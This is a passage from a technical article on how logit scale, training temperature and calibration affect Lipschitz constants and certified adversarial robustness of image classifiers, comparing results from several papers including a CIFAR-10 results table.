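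### How training sets the scale

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does depend on the scale. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin. The loss is 0.127 for a margin of 2 and about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for a margin of 20. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, scaling up its logits always lowers the loss without moving the decision boundary.

Béthune and colleagues prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that this growth has no limit. The loss can approach zero only if the margin of every training image grows without bound. Two images with different labels are a fixed distance apart, so the slope between them must also grow without bound. For example, if a network has a single output, positive for one class and negative for the other, and two such images are a distance of 5 apart, a loss of 0.01 on each image requires outputs of about +4.6 and −4.6,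 and so a slope of at least 1.84. A loss of 0.0001 requires twice that slope. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) has a similar result for any number of classes: the logit function that minimises cross-entropy has no finite Lipschitz constant.

In an MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while validation accuracy stayed at around 99%. This kind of growth in the weights may partly explain why the exact Lipschitz constants computed by Jordan and Dimakis rose during training. Two networks that differ only in how long they trained can therefore have quite different constants but almost the same decision boundary.

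Weight decay shrinks the logits. In a ten-layer ReLU network without biases or normalisation layers, shrinking every weight by 10% multiplies both the logits and the Lipschitz constant by 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, without changing any prediction. In practice weight decay also moves the decision boundary, but some of the fall in the Lipschitz constant comes from rescaling alone.

With label smoothing, the loss is lowest at a finite logit margin. In a typical setting with ten classes, the target probability is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds each of the others by log 91, or about 4.5, and it rises if the margin grows further. Adversarial training also tends to produce smaller logits, as *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* notes. The low Lipschitz constants of adversarially trained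 networks may therefore be partly due to the smaller scale of their logits, as well as to smoothness.

### Slopes of saturated probabilities

Measuring the slope of the class probabilities instead of the logits doesn't solve the problem. With two classes, the probability p of the correct class has slope p(1 − p) times the slope of the margin. In the first network above, a margin of 2 gives p = 0.88. If the margin's slope at the image is 10, the slope of p is 1.05. In the second network, p is within about 2 × 10⁻⁹ of 1 and its slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, so the network with larger logits now looks five million times smoother.

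At the decision boundary the order is reversed. Both networks have p = 0.5 there, so the slopes of their probabilities are 2.5 and 25. The comparison therefore depends on how close to the boundary the slopes are measured. A search that starts at a confidently classified image may find almost no slope to follow and never reach the steep region near the boundary.

### Temperature in 1-Lipschitz networks

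*Pay attention to your loss* starts by observing that dividing a network's logits by its Lipschitz constant L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary, accuracy and adversarial examples. Limiting the constant to 1 therefore excludes no classifier, provided the network's layers can represent the rescaled function. To test this, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with random labels until it fitted 99.96% of them.

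Dividing a network's outputs by its Lipschitz constant L does not by itself improve any certificate, because the margin shrinks by the same factor. A network with L = 1,000 and a margin of 10 becomes a 1-Lipschitz network with a margin of 0.01. For a given boundary between two classes, the 1-Lipschitz function with the largest certificates is the signed distance to that boundary, and its certified radius at each point is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. The ideal classifier's boundary is unknown, so nobody can construct this function for it, and the certificates depend on the function that training finds.

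Training depends strongly on the temperature τ, which in this paper multiplies the output before the loss (many others divide by it). For an output f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x))).

Training a 1-Lipschitz network with temperature τ is equivalent to training a τ-Lipschitz network with the ordinary loss. Suppose the network's output is 0.5 on the wrong side of zero for one image and 0.5 on the right side for another. The gradient of the loss with respect to the output is larger for the misclassified image by a factor of e^(0.5τ). At τ = 1 this factor is 1.6, so training puts nearly as much weight on widening the margin of a correctly classified image as on correcting a mistake. At τ = 20 the factor is 22,000, and training concentrates on the mistakes.

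On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz networks with 0.4 million parameters and varied τ. As τ increased, accuracy rose and robustness fell. With a well-chosen setting, such a network reached 88.2% validation accuracy without shortcuts, batch normalisation or dropout. Béthune and colleagues blame the default of τ = 1 for part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks. As τ approaches zero, training maximises the average signed margin, which can give a poor classifier. They prove that this classifier's error rate can be arbitrarily close to 50%, even for two classes that do not overlap.

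A high temperature also requires more data. In experiments using between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set, networks with a higher τ needed more images to close the gap between training and validation accuracy. Those with a low τ generalised well but reached a ceiling in accuracy.

### Choosing the constant by calibration

In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) use calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy, to help choose the constant. A calibrated network is right on 80% of the images for which it gives its prediction a probability of 0.8. The usual correction for poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a number T chosen on held-out images. T is above 1 for an overconfident network and below 1 for an underconfident one.

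Temperature scaling leaves every certified radius unchanged because it divides the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same T, but training with a different constant produces a different network. A 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network needed its logits multiplied by about 1.85 to be well calibrated. Among networks trained with different constants, the best calibrated had a constant of about 32 and was 24 points more accurate than the 1-Lipschitz network.

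LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) adjusts L, the limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, during training. It sets aside 10% of the training images, and after each pass through the rest it computes the best T on those images and replaces L with L/T. Each of the network's 18 constrained layers is given a limit of L^(1/18), which limits the whole network to L. The limit first rises because an untrained network is underconfident, then falls as the network becomes overconfident. On CIFAR-10, starting values between 0.01 and 10 led to final limits that differed by less than 3%. Once the limit has settled, LiST fixes it and trains for another 100 passes on all the training images.

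Chiron and colleagues prove that the best T equals 1 for some constant L, provided that the best T varies continuously with L and is below 1 at one value of L and above 1 at a larger value. They do not determine whether only one such L exists.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in per cent, averaged over three runs. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy when predictions are grouped by confidence. The offset ξ is subtracted from the correct logit during training, which forces the network to learn a wider margin.

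| Training | Clean | Calibration error | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | Certified, ℓ2 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 4.7 | 0.3 | – |
| Label smoothing | 93.1 | 6.0 | 0.6 | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.0 | 7.7 | 61.9 | – |
| Fixed L = 1 | 63.1 | 23.0 | 47.5 | 55.9 |
| Fixed L = 4 | 78.2 | 13.5 | 51.8 | 62.1 |
| Fixed L = 16 | 85.5 | 3.2 | 46.1 | 47.2 |
| Fixed L = 32 | 86.7 | 1.6 | 41.9 | 30.8 |
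| Fixed L = 128 | 88.6 | 5.5 | 32.8 | 0.8 |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6 | 0.8 | 43.3 | 34.5 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9 | 1.2 | 53.0 | 63.1 |

LiST has the lowest calibration errors, but this advantage is smaller than it looks, because Chiron and colleagues did not apply temperature scaling to any of the other networks. The network with L = 4 is badly underconfident, and dividing its logits by a suitable T would correct much of that without changing any certified radius. Compared with that network, LiST with ξ = 3 gains about one point in both robustness columns and loses about one point of clean accuracy. Its main benefit is replacing a search over constants. Adversarial training remains well ahead under AutoAttack, though it provides no certificate.

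The certified result for ξ = 0 is also uncertain. A second table in the paper gives 25.8% instead of 34.5% for what appears to be the same setting. This difference is several times the reported variation between runs.

Label smoothing can change a network's confidence without making it more robust. The ordinary network was overconfident by 4.7 points and the label-smoothed one underconfident by 4.8, but AutoAttack fooled both on more than 99% of images.

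The fixed-L networks show that the Lipschitz constant can be informative when nothing else sets the scale of the outputs. These networks have the same architecture and loss, and the fraction of correct predictions that survive AutoAttack falls steadily as L rises, from 75% at L = 1 to 66%, 54%, 48% and 37%. Robust accuracy peaks at L = 4 rather than L = 1 because the L = 1 network misclassifies so many images before any attack.

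Certified accuracy falls much faster. A radius of 36/255 requires a margin of 0.2 when L = 1 and 25.6 when L = 128. Cross-entropy is already close to zero at a margin of 10, so minimising it does little to push the margin up to 25.6. The network with L = 128 still resists AutoAttack on a third of the images at a perturbation 3.5 times the certified radius. Most of its missing certificates are therefore due to a loose guarantee rather than actual vulnerability.

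### Certified networks with large constants

In *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023) argue that a low Lipschitz constant is unnecessary for certification and can be harmful. Methods such as GloRo lower the constant, which also shrinks the logits, but the loss is still scaled for logits of the usual size. The loss on correctly classified images therefore stays far from zero, and some of these images remain too close to the decision boundary.

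Their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) divides the output by the network's constant K before computing the loss. For two classes and a target radius ε, it is

log(1 + exp(−(y·f(x)/K − ε)/s)), with s = ε / log((1 − p)/p),

plus a small penalty λK². For a correctly classified image, y·f(x)/K is the certified radius, so the loss works in units of input distance. Multiplying f by ten also multiplies K by ten and leaves everything except the small penalty unchanged. The number p controls the slack, or how leniently the loss treats images inside the margin. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, the loss is 0.69 at a certified radius of 0.15 and 0.10 at a radius of 0.20. With p = 0.25 it falls only to 0.53 over the same distance.

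The scale problem also arises in trained networks. For an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network, CLL gave a Lipschitz constant of 709.3, compared with 15.8 for GloRo. Yet CLL had higher certified accuracy at 36/255 (61.3% against 58.4%) and higher clean accuracy (77.6% against 77.0%). When Losch and colleagues lowered λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹⁰ in another experiment, the constant rose exponentially but certified accuracy hardly changed. Certified accuracy did drop when λ was below 10⁻¹¹, which they could not explain.

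They also use "large" in a second sense, to describe the Lipschitz constant of the network combined with the final scaling in the loss. Including the scaling removes the arbitrary factor. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, this effective constant rose from 7.4 with GloRo to 11.6 with CLL, while certified accuracy rose from 59.6% to 61.4%. On a 20-layer network with orthogonal convolutions, it rose from 5.6 to 14.7, and certified accuracy rose from 62.6% to 64.2%. They conclude that too low an effective constant makes the decision boundary too smooth to fit the data. The pattern did not hold in the eight-layer network, where the effective constant fell from 15.8 to 11.6, or in a much larger network, where it rose from 6.7 to 10.6 with no gain in certified accuracy.

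Losch and colleagues added a temperature to GloRo by multiplying the logits by various fixed factors before the loss, but the effective Lipschitz constant and the accuracy changed little. GloRo lets the weights grow or shrink, so training can cancel the factor. Training cannot do this when the network's Lipschitz constant is fixed at 1, so the temperature then determines how steep the probabilities can be. This difference explains the apparent conflict with the results of Béthune and colleagues.

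### Dividing by the margin

The simplest fix is to divide each image's margin by the slope, which gives a distance in the input space. The division has to come before any averaging. Suppose two images have margins of 1 and 9, and the slope is 10 at both. Dividing the average margin by the slope gives 0.5, which suggests that both images are safe from a perturbation of 0.3. Dividing each margin separately gives radii of 0.1 and 0.9, so only the second image is safe.

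Using the Lipschitz constant of logit differences solves another problem, which is that the constant of the full logit vector can give a certified radius that is much too small. Suppose a network with one input x has logits 101x and 99x. The logit vector has constant 141, which gives a certified radius of 0.01 at x = 1. The difference 2x has constant 2 and gives a radius of 1, the actual distance to the tie at zero. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) builds a training penalty from the constants of logit differences because they give a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. But multiplying the logits by ten still multiplies the constant of their difference by ten, so using differences does not by itself remove the dependence on scale.

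Certified radii avoid both problems, but the upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of ordinary deep networks are too loose to give useful radii. CLEVER divides the margin by an estimated slope instead. This method can be applied to any network, but the estimate can miss steep regions.

Large comparisons have mostly used the Lipschitz constant without dividing it by the margin. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of published defences, plots the local constants of a set of CIFAR-10 networks against their robust accuracy and reports a clear relationship. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures, training methods and settings. They computed the same ratio as Yang and colleagues on training images, and compared it with the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. The rank correlation was only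 −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratio predicted robust accuracy itself better. Kim and colleagues tested margins and slopes as separate measures but did not divide one by the other.

*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) comes closer to the question, but it compares images within one network. In most of the adversarially trained networks it examines, images with a larger logit margin are also further from the decision boundary, with correlations of up to 0.86, though the correlation is weaker in two networks. The scale is the same for every image within a network, so the margin can rank images without being divided by that scale. The result doesn't show how to compare two networks whose logits differ in scale.

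Ranking the seven Lipschitz-limited networks of Chiron and colleagues by certified accuracy gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's second table gives a lower AutoAttack accuracy for LiST with ξ = 0, 41.5%, but the two orders still agree if that table's certified and AutoAttack accuracies for this network replace those in the main table. Ranking by the Lipschitz constant wrongly puts L = 1 ahead of L = 4. It also puts L = 32 ahead of LiST with ξ = 0, which is wrong by the main table's figures. Certified accuracy does better partly because it also counts ordinary mistakes, which the constant does not measure. The networks also share one architecture and nearly the same loss, so their scales differ less than those of independently trained networks.

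None of these studies tests whether a slope divided by the margin predicts robust accuracy better than the raw constant across many independently trained networks. The 1,344 networks of Kim and colleagues would suit this test, which needs only each image's logit margin in addition to the slopes they measured.
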